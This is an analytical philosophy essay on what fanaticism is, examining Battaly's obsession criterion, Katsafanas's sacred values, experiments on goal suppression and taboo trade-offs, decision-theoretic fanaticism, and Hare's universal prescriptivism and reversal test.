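But Kruglanski and Battaly mean different things by the one dominant goal. According to Kruglanski, the dominant need of violent extremists is the quest for significance, the desire to matter and be respected, and their cause is only a means to it. If Devon Arthurs, the neo-Nazi who converted to Islam, wanted above all to matter, his dominant need stayed the same, whereas on Battaly's account the object of his fanaticism changed.

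The quest for significance is also a very broad explanation. Kruglanski includes vengeance, devotion to a leader, the rewards of paradise and even the salaries of ISIS fighters, because wages let a man provide for his family and earn their admiration. If all these count as wanting significance, it is hard to think of a motive that would show another need was dominant.

### Experiments on suppressed goals

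The best evidence for crowding out comes from experiments on more ordinary goals. Kopetz (2007), in *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit*, recruited 61 psychology students at lunchtime and kept the 43 who watched their diet and hadn't yet eaten. In a word-recognition task, one group saw mostly words about eating and the other saw mostly neutral words. The students then chose what they wanted from a list of 20 foods, half healthy and half unhealthy but tasty. Afterwards, Kopetz measured how quickly they recognised words related to dieting. She concluded that a stronger commitment to eating inhibited the goal of dieting, which then no longer limited what the students chose.

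Kruglanski describes a similar result from experiments that he, Kopetz and two colleagues published in 2011. Students who cared equally about enjoying food and controlling their weight wrote down what they might have for lunch. The experimenters strengthened some students' commitment to enjoying food by having them think about its value and the obstacles to it. These students listed more foods than the others, and the additional foods were tastier and had more calories.

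In another of her studies, Kopetz gave 104 students the goal of being healthy and a list of 30 activities that serve it. While they picked the ones they were doing or planning to do, she flashed words related to a rival goal on the screen too briefly for them to read. Students shown no rival goal picked 22.5 activities on average. Those with the rival goal of doing well in school picked 18.5, apparently because they were looking for activities that would serve both goals. Those whose rival goal was drinking alcohol, which shared no activities with being healthy, picked 21.5. Kopetz thinks that these students had given up reconciling the two goals and shut out the thought of drinking. They were slower to recognise alcohol words after seeing health words (572 milliseconds) than after neutral words (552).

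This difference of 20 milliseconds appeared for only one of the three rival goals in the study and was of borderline statistical significance (p = .05). Kopetz also acknowledges that drinking is a narrower goal than doing well in school, so it may have motivated the students less to begin with. Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski offer broader support in the six studies of *Forgetting all else* (2002). They consistently found that alternative goals came to mind less readily for people committed to one goal. The effect was stronger when an alternative served the same broader purpose, and weaker when it helped with the main goal. A campaigner may therefore remember lunch, which keeps her going, more easily than a rival campaign for the same cause.

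These experiments make it plausible that people can suppress a goal without deciding that it matters less, but they don't show that fanatics do this for years. The evidence from real lives is weaker. *Ambition and extreme behavior* cites a finding that more workaholic people are less satisfied with their family, friends and community, but unhappiness at home might also drive people to work more.

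In *Living on the Edge*, Moskalenko and Kruglanski (2025), two supporters of the theory, restate it and rely on experiments in which American adults recalled a humiliation and then reported a stronger wish for certainty, which was associated with more extreme political views. These results support a link between lost significance and extremism, but they do not test crowding out, because someone's political views can become more extreme while she cares about her friends and her health as much as before.

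### The starving person and the devoted parent

Katsafanas objects that Battaly's conditions fail to distinguish fanaticism from obsession. His first case is a person who desperately needs food. She wants food more than anything else, thinks about it constantly and neglects everything else to get it, but it would be odd to call her a fanatic.

Battaly could reply that hunger passes, whereas a fanatic has a lasting disposition. But nearly everyone is disposed to become preoccupied with food if starved, so she would have to require a disposition that shows itself in ordinary circumstances. This excludes a hiker lost for a week, but it doesn't clearly exclude a prisoner whose guards have starved him for years, since starvation is ordinary for him. To exclude the prisoner, Battaly would have to say that his focus on food isn't obsessive, presumably because he needs food to live.

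Moskalenko and Kruglanski say that people deprived of significance pursue it as single-mindedly as a starving person pursues food. The comparison is reasonable if they are looking for a common mechanism, but less helpful to someone who wants a definition, which must distinguish the fanatic from the starving person.

Katsafanas's other case is a parent whose concern for her child outweighs all her other motivations. She spends most of her time and energy on the child, and her career and friendships suffer. Katsafanas says this is relatively common. He considers it obsessive and says it may be "cramped or blinkered", but he wouldn't call it fanatical. Battaly could dispute that the parent is obsessed. She could also accept that the parent is a fanatic, which isn't a criticism if fanaticism is neutral.

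Katsafanas again relies on ordinary usage when he describes what we would "typically" call fanatical. Ordinary usage also includes baseball fanatics, so this case alone shouldn't move Battaly very much. Katsafanas makes a better argument in the same paper, about a man who is resolutely committed to his lover, makes sacrifices for her and puts her before everyone else. None of this seems pathological. Katsafanas thinks it starts to seem so if the man needs everyone to acknowledge her as superior and feels that her status is diminished when they don't. The man may love her no more than before, and she already came first, so if we share Katsafanas's reaction, something other than the priority of the goal explains it.

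### Artists and athletes

Ruth Rebecca Tietjen's *Religious Zeal, Affective Fragility, and the Tragedy of Human Existence* (2023) observes that devoting one's whole life to art, science or caring for others attracts admiration, or at least fascination. This admiration is conditional, because people ask whether the pursuit deserves a whole life, and they may think less of an artist who misuses his power over others.

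A violinist who practises ten hours a day and has lost touch with all her friends, whom she misses, seems to meet Battaly's three conditions. People would disagree about whether to call her a fanatic, so she is a less useful test than the starving person. It is more informative to ask why she practises. Kopetz calls activities that serve several goals at once "multifinal", and playing the violin might give this woman an income, company and her father's approval as well as music. She would then be pursuing several goals through one activity, which counting her hours of practice wouldn't reveal.

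Another example is the athlete who trains through injury. *The absorption-addiction model of celebrity worship*, which applies the imbalance theory to fans, notes that the public may admire an athlete for training extremely hard, although highly dedicated athletes often get injured. If a runner gave lexical priority to winning, she would rest whenever rest improved her chances. If she keeps running on a damaged knee and ruins her season, her training may have crowded out even the thoughts that would have helped her win, or she may have cared more about training than about winning.

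### What "obsessive" adds

Battaly's replies depend heavily on the word "obsessive", which appears in some form in all three conditions. She says that a person's motivation, focus and behaviour must *objectively* count as obsessive, so neither a fan's denial nor his wife's complaint can settle the matter alone. But she needs a standard for what counts, and each of the obvious candidates creates a problem for her.

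Obsession might mean an unusual degree of interest. The parent in Katsafanas's example would then not count as obsessed, because so many people are like her. But people would also stop being fanatics once enough others joined them, and Kruglanski points out that extremism can spread to most of a population, as when a whole society mobilises for war.

Loss of control is easier to investigate. Oregon State University describes research on compulsive sports fans, one of whom missed his sister's wedding and played this down because he had made it to the reception. The researchers' survey asked how much people's lives centred on sport, how much they thought about it and how well they could control their consumption of it. Researchers could use such a survey whether they love baseball or find it pointless. However, a fan who wholeheartedly approves of his habits never tries to stop, so he may show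 no loss of control. Battaly's fanatics need not act against their better judgement, so she can't require loss of control.

She might say instead that people are obsessed when they give something more attention than it deserves. This handles the prisoner and probably the parent, but it requires the judgement about goals that a neutral definition was supposed to avoid. Calhoun and Wilberforce would disagree about whether an abolitionist was obsessed because they disagreed about how much slavery mattered. The definition would also make fanaticism a fault in every case, which Battaly denies.

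The version that best fits the rest of Battaly's account measures obsession by how much a person gives up of what they themselves strongly want. Anyone can apply this measure without judging the goal. But "obsessive" then only sets a high threshold for the neglect that the conditions already describe, and both the starved prisoner and the devoted parent may well exceed it. Battaly can keep her definition neutral, but probably only by counting both as fanatics.

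### Two causes, or a small part of a life

Nineteenth-century Americans diagnosed obsession with a single subject as monomania. According to Katsafanas, contemporaries most commonly saw John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid on Harpers Ferry in 1859, as a monomaniac. A monomaniac could behave normally in most situations but would give up friends, family and even life for one goal.

A fanatic can probably have more than one overriding goal. Imagine a man who would give up his career, friends and health for his nation, and would do the same for his church. The two rarely conflict, but if the government closes the churches, he will have to choose between them. Whichever he gives up was never strictly an overriding goal, yet he was still a fanatic about it the day before. Battaly allows for people like him by requiring only that the goal be one of very few motivations that consistently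 outweigh nearly all the others. Katsafanas's account also allows a fanatic to have several sacred values, none of which he will trade for ordinary ones.

There is still a practical limit on the number of causes, because someone who divides her attention among twelve can't neglect very much for any one of them. We might also describe the man's two causes as a single goal, a Christian nation, so the number depends partly on what we count as one goal.

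Battaly's account faces a more damaging objection if someone can be fanatical about a goal that takes up little of his life. A member of a terrorist group might spend ten years working in a bank and coaching children's football, then bomb a station when his commander tells him to. He was surely a fanatic before the order came. Battaly might say that the job and the football were his cover, so the goal ruled his life all along. But if he coached because he enjoyed it and went for months without thinking about the group, she would have to say that he was disposed to focus on the goal whenever an opportunity arose. Most parents are similarly disposed to drop everything when their child is in danger, so if an unused disposition like this counts as obsessive, nearly all of them are fanatics.

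A less violent example is a father who seldom thinks about religion but never speaks to his son again after the son marries outside the faith. He loves his son, so he gives up something he strongly wants. But he probably doesn't meet the condition about focus, since religion takes up perhaps an hour of his week. If we still want to call him a fanatic, it may be because of what he was willing to do to his son, while Battaly's conditions cover only what the father himself has lost.

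## Willingness to sacrifice other values

The father who never speaks to his son again imposes one loss on himself and another on his son. Philosophers who call willingness to sacrifice a mark of fanaticism can mean either kind of loss. In the cases they discuss, people sacrifice four things: their own comfort or life, their other goals, other people's interests, and other people's lives.

Risking one's own life is the most striking sacrifice, but it is poor evidence of fanaticism. Katsafanas recounts how, in 2016, more than 2,000 American military veterans travelled to Standing Rock, North Dakota, to act as human shields for people protesting against an oil pipeline. Police had fired rubber bullets at the protesters and sprayed them with water cannons in freezing weather. One veteran, Vincent Emanuele, said, "You might as well die for something that means something." The veterans risked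 only their own lives, whereas Charles Freeman killed a child who had not consented.

Accounts of fanaticism differ in what sacrifice they require. The Enlightenment account doesn't mention sacrifice. Battaly requires the agent to neglect other things he strongly wants, so his own comfort counts only if he strongly wants it. Cassam's fanatic must be willing to trample on other people's interests and to sacrifice both himself and others, which presumably includes killing them. Katsafanas's own four conditions don't mention sacrifice either, but one requires the fanatic to hold a sacred value, which he will not give up for anything he values in the ordinary way. What he would sacrifice therefore depends on what conflicts with that value.

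The word "sacrifice" also doesn't fit some fanatics, because people sacrifice only what they value. Freeman loved his daughter, but an inquisitor who thinks heretics' lives are worthless gives up nothing he cares about when he burns them. If the criterion measured what the agent is willing to lose, this inquisitor would seem less fanatical than a colleague who weeps over every victim. Katsafanas describes the feature common to recent accounts as a willingness to "impose costs" on oneself and others. This wording is better because the harm to the heretic counts whatever the inquisitor feels about it.

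### What makes a value sacred

Katsafanas took the idea of a sacred value from psychology and gave it a stricter definition. On his account, a value is sacred to an agent if it is:

1. *Inviolable*: she must not sacrifice it for any ordinary value, whatever the quantities of each.
2. *Incontestable*: she must not even contemplate trading or sacrificing it for most or all other values.
3. *Dialectically invulnerable*: as with devotion, no argument would dislodge her commitment to it.

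The first two conditions are rules that the agent accepts but might break. A man who considers his grandfather's medals sacred may still sell them when he can't pay the rent, and feel that he has done something unforgivable. The sale alone doesn't prove that the medals were never sacred to him.

The second and third conditions are in some tension. Katsafanas lets the agent do thought experiments about her value, but many of these involve imagining what she would trade for it. He could say that the agent may imagine a trade as an exercise but may not consider making it. This distinction seems reasonable, but it may be hard to apply to someone who keeps returning to the same exercise.

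In his 2019 paper, Katsafanas also required sacred values to involve characteristic emotions, such as reverence, dread and awe. In his later book, he treats them as typical but not essential, so on this later account a person can hold a sacred value calmly.

The psychological definition comes from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), which calls a value sacred if a moral community treats it as having "infinite or transcendental significance" that rules out comparing it with ordinary values or trading it for them. Katsafanas instead defines the term by how one person is committed. A man who is alone in thinking a certain forest untouchable therefore has a sacred value on Katsafanas's definition, but not on the psychological one.

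Tetlock and colleagues also explain why merely thinking about a trade might be wrong, writing that "to compare is to destroy." Shoppers feel no shame in comparing apples and oranges, even though the comparison is hard. But part of being someone's friend is refusing to put a price on them. If a man works out how much money he would take to betray his friend, he has already failed the friend to some extent, even if he then decides not to do it.

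### Experiments on taboo trades

Tetlock and colleagues call an exchange of something sacred for money or another ordinary good a taboo trade-off. In one experiment, they asked political activists about routine purchases, such as houses and gardening services, and about things Americans can't legally sell, such as body organs, votes and babies. They expected the activists' politics to affect which trades they considered taboo. A free-market libertarian might let adults sell their own kidneys, while a Marxist might object even to some ordinary sales.

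Another experiment concerned a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to save a dying boy. For some participants, the alternative was to keep a million dollars for the hospital's other needs. For others, it was to save a different child. The researchers call this second choice a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. They also varied which option the administrator chose and whether he found the decision easy or thought about it for a long time.

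Participants were more outraged by the taboo trade-off. They also thought worse of an administrator who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who saved him at once, although the boy lived either way. When the choice was between two children, they thought better of the administrator for deliberating longer. This supports the idea that people object to the comparison itself as well as to its result. Taboo trade-offs also led participants to reaffirm the threatened value, for example by offering to help a campaign for organ donation, which the researchers call moral cleansing.

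These experiments measure what people say about someone else's choice. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a community's declared policy is an "expressed preference" that its members' actual choices may not match. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. A hospital that refuses to pay for an operation can say that it is saving money, or that it is keeping the money for other patients. If the second description wins people over, their refusal to trade life for money was less absolute than they claimed.

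This makes it hard to identify sacred values by asking people about them. It also suggests a way to keep the criterion: most people only claim to refuse all trades, while the fanatic actually refuses them. Testing this requires studying people who have a stake in the trade, and most psychology students have no stake in an auction of babies.

### Offering money for land

*Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges et al., 2007) reports a series of experiments in which Israelis and Palestinians considered hypothetical peace deals that required their own side to compromise on an issue many of them held sacred. The experiments compared reactions to this compromise alone with reactions when the deal also included a material incentive or a symbolic compromise by the other side over one of its own sacred values.

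Katsafanas cites some figures from this research, taken from a later review by Ginges and Atran. Of 601 Jewish settlers surveyed in the territories that Israel occupied after the 1967 war, 46 per cent said that no extreme circumstances would make it permissible to give away part of the Land of Israel. Among Palestinians, 80 per cent refused to give up the right of return, the claim of refugees and their descendants to go back to what is now Israel, in exchange for a Palestinian state in the West Bank and Gaza.

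Settlers became more hostile and less willing to compromise when the deal offered Israel an end to the conflict plus 100 billion dollars from the United States. Palestinians also opposed a deal more strongly when it included long-term economic help for every family, and they became more likely to support violence against it, including suicide bombings. But violent opposition fell when the adversary made a symbolic compromise over something it held sacred.

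A very large but finite weight doesn't predict this. If a settler valued the land at a trillion dollars, 100 billion would be too little, but adding it to an offer shouldn't make the offer more offensive. The idea of a taboo trade-off explains both results, because offering money treats the land as merchandise, while a concession by the other side makes the deal an exchange of one sacred thing for another. Katsafanas's definition allows for such an exchange, since inviolability only forbids sacrificing a sacred value for an *ordinary* one.

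However, Katsafanas considers a more ordinary explanation, that a large payment makes a deal look like a trick, or that people fear the deal won't last and will leave them vulnerable. He accepts that one could question any particular case this way, but thinks the body of research is now too large for anyone to deny that the phenomenon is real. The result about symbolic concessions fits both explanations, because an enemy who gives up something he holds sacred shows that he is serious, which would also reassure a participant who was only worried about being cheated.

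Much of the other support comes from the same researchers. In a text published by the Library of Social Science (2016), Atran says that he, Ginges and Douglas Medin found similar backfire effects in research that included Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod note that they surveyed random samples of three publics in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict rather than American student volunteers, and that they also interviewed leaders. This answers the complaint about students, but other teams would still need to repeat the experiments. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review from the same research programme, says more cautiously that material incentives "could well backfire", and grants that groups competing for power and resources may also calculate a great deal.

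Even if we accept the results, they don't show that 46 per cent of the settlers were fanatics. The question concerned what is permissible, so a settler could answer no and never threaten anyone. It also tested only whether he considered the land inviolable. He might still have changed his mind if a rabbi he respected had argued that scripture permits giving up land to save lives.

### People who refuse to trade

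A value can meet all three of Katsafanas's conditions for being sacred without making the person who holds it a fanatic. A child's place in the family is an example. Most parents would not sell a child for any sum. Many would be insulted by the question, and a mother who asked for time to think about the price would horrify her friends. Parents would probably still refuse if an economist argued that the buyers were kind and rich and they could find no flaw in the argument.

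Her refusal usually doesn't harm other people, so a defender of the criterion might say that she has not been tested. A man who will not torture anyone, whatever the benefit, is a harder case. Suppose that torturing a prisoner would reveal where a bomb is, and that 50 people will die if it explodes. If the man still refuses, he is willing to let 50 people die for the sake of his value, and to that extent he is willing to impose terrible harm on others. Some people would call him wrong, or too concerned with his own moral purity, but it would be strange to call him a fanatic for refusing to torture a prisoner.

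Whole societies endorse values of this sort. The German constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable, and the American Declaration of Independence calls certain rights "unalienable". Katsafanas also cites the American philosopher John Rawls, who wrote that each person has an inviolability based on justice that "even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override". If refusing to trade one value for others were enough to make someone a fanatic, anyone who sincerely accepted these documents would be one.

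Katsafanas can accept all these cases, because holding a sacred value is only one of his four conditions for fanaticism. The cases also undermine the attempt to rescue the criterion by limiting it to people who really do refuse every trade, since the mother's refusal is sincere.

### Prohibitions and goals

A man who won't torture has a value that restricts what he himself may do, and he can follow it perfectly by doing nothing. Another man might hate torture just as much but aim for as little of it in the world as possible. Suppose a gang tells each man that it will torture five people unless he tortures one. The first man refuses, and the second tortures one person to spare the five. Neither would torture for money, but the second man's value can require him to commit the act he hates.

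The difference between a prohibition on one's own acts and the goal that nobody act that way matters for fanaticism, because the prohibition gives no reason to interfere with other people. A believer who thinks only that he must never blaspheme can obey by watching what he says. But if he thinks that there must be no blasphemy at all, he also has a reason to silence his neighbour, which may be the most effective thing he can do. If nothing else counts for him against this goal, any means that works will seem permissible.

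Katsafanas's definition doesn't separate refusing to sacrifice a value from being willing to sacrifice other values to promote it. An agent with an inviolable sacred value must not sacrifice it for an ordinary one, but that leaves open how much she must do to promote it. Katsafanas's favourite illustration is the Catholic Church's view that innocent human life is inviolable, so that deliberately and directly killing an innocent person is always gravely wrong. Yet the Church doesn't require people to preserve life by every available means. The American bishops' directives on health care, which he quotes in a note, allow a patient to forgo treatment that offers no reasonable hope of benefit or imposes excessive expense on the family.

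The philosopher Peter Singer holds nearly the opposite view. He allows trade-offs involving human life, and thinks, for example, that it can make sense not to preserve the life of a severely disabled infant. But he also argues that people in rich countries ought to give up restaurants, holidays and most other luxuries to save the lives of the very poor. On this point, he asks for much greater sacrifices than the bishops do, although they consider life sacred and he does not. A refusal to trade and a willingness to sacrifice can therefore each occur without the other.

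Katsafanas argues that Singer and the Church differ in more than how much weight they give a life. If the Church only valued a life somewhat more than Singer does, adding the value of some number of apples to Singer's valuation would make it equal to the Church's. This is an absurd description of their disagreement. He concedes that one could still describe the difference in terms of weights, but thinks doing so would explain nothing.

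Katsafanas also denies that the difference is merely that the Church believes in moral prohibitions. Kant believed in them too, but he thought that an officer who kills in a duel to preserve military honour, or an unmarried mother who kills her newborn to avoid disgrace, should be exempt from the usual punishment for murder. Katsafanas infers that honour can seem to outweigh life for Kant. The example is weaker than it looks, because Kant could think a killing is wrong while doubting that the state should punish it as murder. Katsafanas's general point is still correct, since a prohibition can have exceptions.

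A single value can include both a prohibition and a goal. Germany's constitution requires the state both to respect human dignity and to protect it, and these duties can conflict. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to protect people on the ground, because doing so would violate the dignity of the innocent people on board. The court gave priority to the state's duty not to violate dignity itself, whereas an official who thought only of protecting as many people as possible might shoot the plane down.

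The same ambiguity affects one of Katsafanas's suggestions about which values can lead to fanaticism. He thinks that nobody could be wholeheartedly fanatical about freedom from coercion, because a person who fully accepts this value won't coerce others into accepting it. That is right if the value forbids coercing anyone. But a person who wants there to be as little coercion as possible could, wholeheartedly and without contradiction, imprison a hundred people whom he expects to enslave a thousand.

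However, the distinction doesn't separate fanatics from everyone else. A parent who refuses a blood transfusion for a child on religious grounds may be observing a prohibition on his own acts, and the child may die as a result. People would disagree about whether he is a fanatic, but he is certainly willing to let someone else die for the sake of his value. A prohibition is usually safer for other people because it requires the agent to hold back, but it doesn't protect people who depend on him to act.

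### Whether the goal justifies the sacrifice

In his 2024 paper, Katsafanas argues that willingness to sacrifice oneself and others for a value doesn't show that someone is a fanatic, because "acceptance of the value may legitimate the sacrifices". How much a person should give up depends on what their goal is and how highly they rank it. For example, someone devoted to ending slavery may have to impose extreme sacrifices on others, which someone devoted to yoga has no reason to do.

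Katsafanas's *Group Fanaticism and Narratives of Ressentiment* uses the Allied governments of the Second World War as an example of groups that promoted violence without being fanatical. Those governments sent their own soldiers to die and killed many other people. If readiness to sacrifice lives were sufficient for fanaticism, it would be hard to fight even a defensive war without fanatics in charge.

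But Katsafanas's phrase is ambiguous. It might mean that the sacrifice is justified *in the eyes of the person* who accepts the value, which is true of nearly every fanatic, including Freeman. Or it might mean that the value *really does* justify the sacrifice. Freeman then fails the test, but we can't apply it without judging his goal, which Katsafanas wants to avoid. Katsafanas's objection works on either reading, because he only needs one person who is willing to make great sacrifices and is not a fanatic, but the ambiguity becomes a problem when someone tries to repair the criterion.

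The criterion could be repaired by counting a person as fanatical only if he is willing to sacrifice more than his goal is worth. If we measure its worth by his own valuation, a consistent fanatic will never count as fanatical, since he values the goal enormously. If we measure it by its actual worth, we have to judge the goal first, as we do with Cassam's "perverted ideals".

Two narrower versions of proportion avoid this difficulty. Under the first, an agent fails the test if he imposes costs that his goal doesn't require. Suppose one saboteur stops a pipeline by closing a valve, and another stops it by blowing up a pumping station with six workers inside, knowing that closing the valve would have worked just as well. Supporters and opponents of the pipeline can see equally clearly what is wrong with the bomber. This version identifies cruelty and carelessness, but a fanatic who kills exactly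 as many people as his goal requires would pass.

The other version asks whether the agent becomes less willing to sacrifice other values when less is at stake. Suppose a third saboteur would kill six workers to stop the pipeline forever. If he would not kill them to delay it for an afternoon, he is weighing something against his goal, even if he weighs it badly. If he would kill them just as readily for the afternoon, he gives their lives no weight against even a tiny gain toward his goal. This comes close to what people find frightening in a fanatic, and one can test for it without deciding whether the pipeline is a good idea.

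Insensitivity to the stakes still isn't sufficient for fanaticism. The man who won't torture has it too, since he refuses whether the bomb would kill five people or 5,000. We could apply the test only to goals that someone is trying to promote, but then it would miss the parent who refuses the transfusion. And the saboteur who would kill for a complete victory but not for an afternoon's delay is sensitive to the stakes, yet he may well be a fanatic. Considering proportion improves the criterion by identifying one especially alarming kind of person, but it doesn't define fanaticism.

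### Tiny chances of enormous goods

Decision theorists use the word "fanaticism" for a view about risk. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that a chance ε of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain.

Suppose a rescue service can save 100 people for certain. It could instead spend the money on a project that has a one-in-a-million chance of saving many more and will otherwise save nobody. If each life counts equally, an agent who maximises expected value multiplies the number of lives by the chance of saving them:

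- If the project could save 200 million people, its expected value is 200,000,000 × 0.000001 = 200 lives. This is more than 100, so the agent funds the project.
- If it could save 50 million people, its expected value is 50 lives, so the agent rescues the 100.

In the first case, 100 people will almost certainly die for nothing. This agent considers the two options equally good at 100 million lives. Wilkinson's definition is less demanding than expected value, since an agent who required a trillion lives would still be fanatical.

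As Jake sketches it, Wilkinson's main argument relies on two principles. One is that a large enough increase in the good at stake can always make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. The other is transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A 99 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people seems better than saving 100 for certain, and a 98.01 per cent chance of saving 10,000 seems better again. Each step multiplies the number of people by ten and the chance by 0.99. After 1,375 steps, the chance is just under one in a million, and the number of people is finite but has 1,378 digits. By transitivity, this gamble is better than saving 100 people for certain. The same procedure works for any starting value and any tiny probability, so fanaticism follows.

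Many people would rather reject a premise than accept this conclusion, because it seems to let anyone exploit an agent by making a sufficiently extravagant promise. In the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, for example, an unarmed stranger talks a man into handing over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. But Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every option has a serious drawback. A theory can be reckless, and give up any sure good for a minute chance of a vast one. It can be timid, and sometimes refuse a minute extra risk no matter how large the gain. Or it can give up transitivity.

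An agent can be timid by having a bounded utility function, in which additional goods add less and less value and the total never passes some limit. Jake expects superintelligent AI systems to reach fanatical verdicts if they maximise expected utility. A commenter on Jake's post thought that such systems would probably either be fanatical or have bounded utility functions, and said that bounds are not that bad compared with fanaticism. Jake answered that it is difficult to set a bound without choosing it arbitrarily.

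Wilkinson also argues, in what he calls the Indology objection, that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to choose a safe option even though she knows she would prefer the risky one if she first learned how well people lived in ancient India, whatever she learned. It seems perverse for her not to choose the risky option straight away. Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principle behind this argument is inconsistent with fanaticism, and he says the same about an argument by Beckstead and Thomas. This objection is more serious than calling fanaticism absurd, because it argues against fanaticism from the fanatic's own premises. But it does not address Wilkinson's series of 99 per cent steps, so anyone who rejects his conclusion still has to say which step is mistaken or give up transitivity.

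A decision-theoretic fanatic will trade anything at some finite rate, unlike a fanatic with a sacred value. The rescue service abandons 100 people for a large enough prize and goes back to them when the prize shrinks. A settler who says that no circumstances could justify giving up land would refuse any offer, and the experiments suggest that a better offer might make him angrier. Tetlock's participants disapproved of an administrator just for taking a long time to decide, so they would probably be appalled by the rescue service's calculation.

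The two kinds of fanatic can behave alike, because both may act against very long odds. One guerrilla might keep fighting a hopeless war because he has multiplied a tiny chance of victory by the enormous value he expects from it. Another might give little thought to his chances, which is how Katsafanas describes the fanatic. We could tell them apart by convincing both that victory would bring only a thousandth of the benefits they had expected, because the first guerrilla might then stop fighting.

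Pascal's wager falls between fanaticism as Wilkinson defines it and the holding of a sacred value. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance that God exists makes it rational to bet on him, because the reward is infinite. Wilkinson's definition concerns finite values. Because an infinite reward outweighs every finite one, a person convinced by the wager would refuse to give up his faith for any earthly good, as if it were inviolable. But he refuses because he has compared faith with other things, which the holder of a sacred value may not do. He might also give up his faith if someone pointed out that a different god could offer the same reward for the opposite behaviour.

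## Hare's account of ideals placed above people's interests

People who sacrifice others for a goal often have a double standard, because they would object if someone did the same to them. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) developed a theory of moral reasoning that exposes this double standard. He then had to address fanatics, his term for people who would accept for themselves everything they do to their victims.

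### How moral judgements commit the speaker

Hare's theory, universal prescriptivism, makes two claims about moral judgements, such as the judgement that someone ought to do something. The first is that they are prescriptive, so anyone who sincerely agrees that he ought to do something is telling himself to do it. The second is that they are universalisable, so anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every relevantly similar case, whichever role he would occupy in it, because who occupies a role is never a relevant difference.

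The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells his standard example. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison. If B says only "I will put A into prison", Hare has no argument against him, because B hasn't made a moral claim. But if B says he *ought* to do it, he accepts a principle such as "creditors should imprison debtors when there is no other way to get the money". Under the same principle, C should imprison B. B probably doesn't want that, so he has to take back his "ought".

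The argument still applies if B has no debts, since his principle implies that he should go to prison if he is ever in A's position. Making the principle narrower doesn't help him either. Suppose B has red hair and C doesn't, and B says that only red-haired creditors may imprison people. He must then accept going to prison if he ever owes money to someone with red hair.

However, the argument depends on B's not wanting to go to prison, as well as on logic. Nearly everyone would share that aversion, but if B is so convinced that debtors deserve harsh treatment that he would want it for himself too, he can keep his "ought" without contradicting himself.

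### The liberal and the fanatic

In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) describes fanatics by distinguishing ideals from interests. A person's interests are what he wants or needs for his own life, such as food, freedom and not being killed. His ideals are what he thinks good in itself, such as courage, racial purity or the punishment of debtors. When only interests conflict, people can imagine themselves on each side and look for a principle they could accept from both. Imagining the other side is much less likely to move someone who cares about an ideal and doesn't mind who suffers for it, himself included.

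Hare wrote that it "would indeed be a scandal" if nobody could argue against a person who ruthlessly trampled on other people's interests for the sake of his ideals. He included the freedom to pursue different ideals among these interests. Cassam's definition of the fanatic also uses the image of trampling.

Hare's liberal has ideals too, but subordinates them to a principle that takes everyone's interests into account, while his fanatic lets an ideal override those interests. Two women might both believe that drinking degrades human beings. One argues with her neighbours about it but votes to keep the local pub open because they enjoy going there. The other votes to close it, and sincerely says that she would want it closed even if she were its most devoted customer. They may be equally sure of their ideal, but only the second treats it as Hare's fanatic would. Hare's distinction doesn't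 depend on how much harm the ideal does, so it applies even to a vote about a pub.

### The reversal test

Hare's main example is a Nazi who thinks that a good society must have no Jews in it. As Oliveira (2021), in *Fanático moral*, explains, Hare asks what this man would say if he saw irrefutable proof that he and his own family were Jewish. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The Nazi judges that Jews ought to be killed because they are Jewish.
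2. The judgement is universalisable, so it covers him and his children if they are Jewish.
3. It is also prescriptive, so he must sincerely want them to die in that case.
4. If he doesn't want this, he can't sincerely make the judgement and has to give it up.
5. If he does want it, he has been consistent, and he is a fanatic.

Hare expected almost everyone to give up at the fourth step. A man who joins in the persecution to get his neighbour's shop, and who says that Jews "ought" to go without ever having thought about it, is inconsistent by Hare's test, which makes him a hypocrite but not a fanatic. The sincere Nazi, who is a fanatic, meets every requirement of Hare's logic and has reasoned better than the hypocrite. This makes Hare's criterion very different from the others, since Locke and Kant thought the fanatic had reasoned badly about the thing that mattered most to him.

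Hare's terminology qualifies the acquittal slightly. According to Oliveira, Hare calls people impure fanatics if they reason incorrectly, don't know the relevant facts, or can't properly imagine being in their victims' place. They would probably abandon their ideal if someone corrected the mistake. A pure fanatic makes none of these mistakes and still keeps the ideal. Charles Freeman would be an impure fanatic, because he killed his daughter in the belief that she would soon be alive again. Even if he had sincerely been willing to change places with her, he would have been agreeing to a death he believed was temporary.

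Oliveira also reports that, for Hare, an uncritical and uncompromising attitude distinguishes the fanatic, not the content of his ideal. The pure fanatic is uncompromising, but he isn't uncritical, because he knows all the facts, has imagined himself as the victim and has followed the argument to the end. "Uncritical" better describes impure fanatics, who make up nearly all actual cases.

The test is also hard to carry out. A Nazi who knows that he has no Jewish ancestors can answer yes without risking anything. Even if he discovered that he was Jewish and ran away, his answer might have been sincere and he might have been too frightened to act on his judgement. Hare allowed that psychological incapacity can stop people from doing what they think they ought to do. The test is therefore more useful to someone who asks himself the question honestly than to an outsider trying to identify fanatics.

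### Whether logic can exclude the fanatic

In 1963 Hare did not claim to have refuted the pure fanatic. He thought it was enough that "hardly anybody" would take this way of escaping the argument "with his eyes open". He allowed that some people might oppose interracial marriage so strongly that they would accept for themselves everything they inflict to prevent it, but he thought such people were "surely very few".

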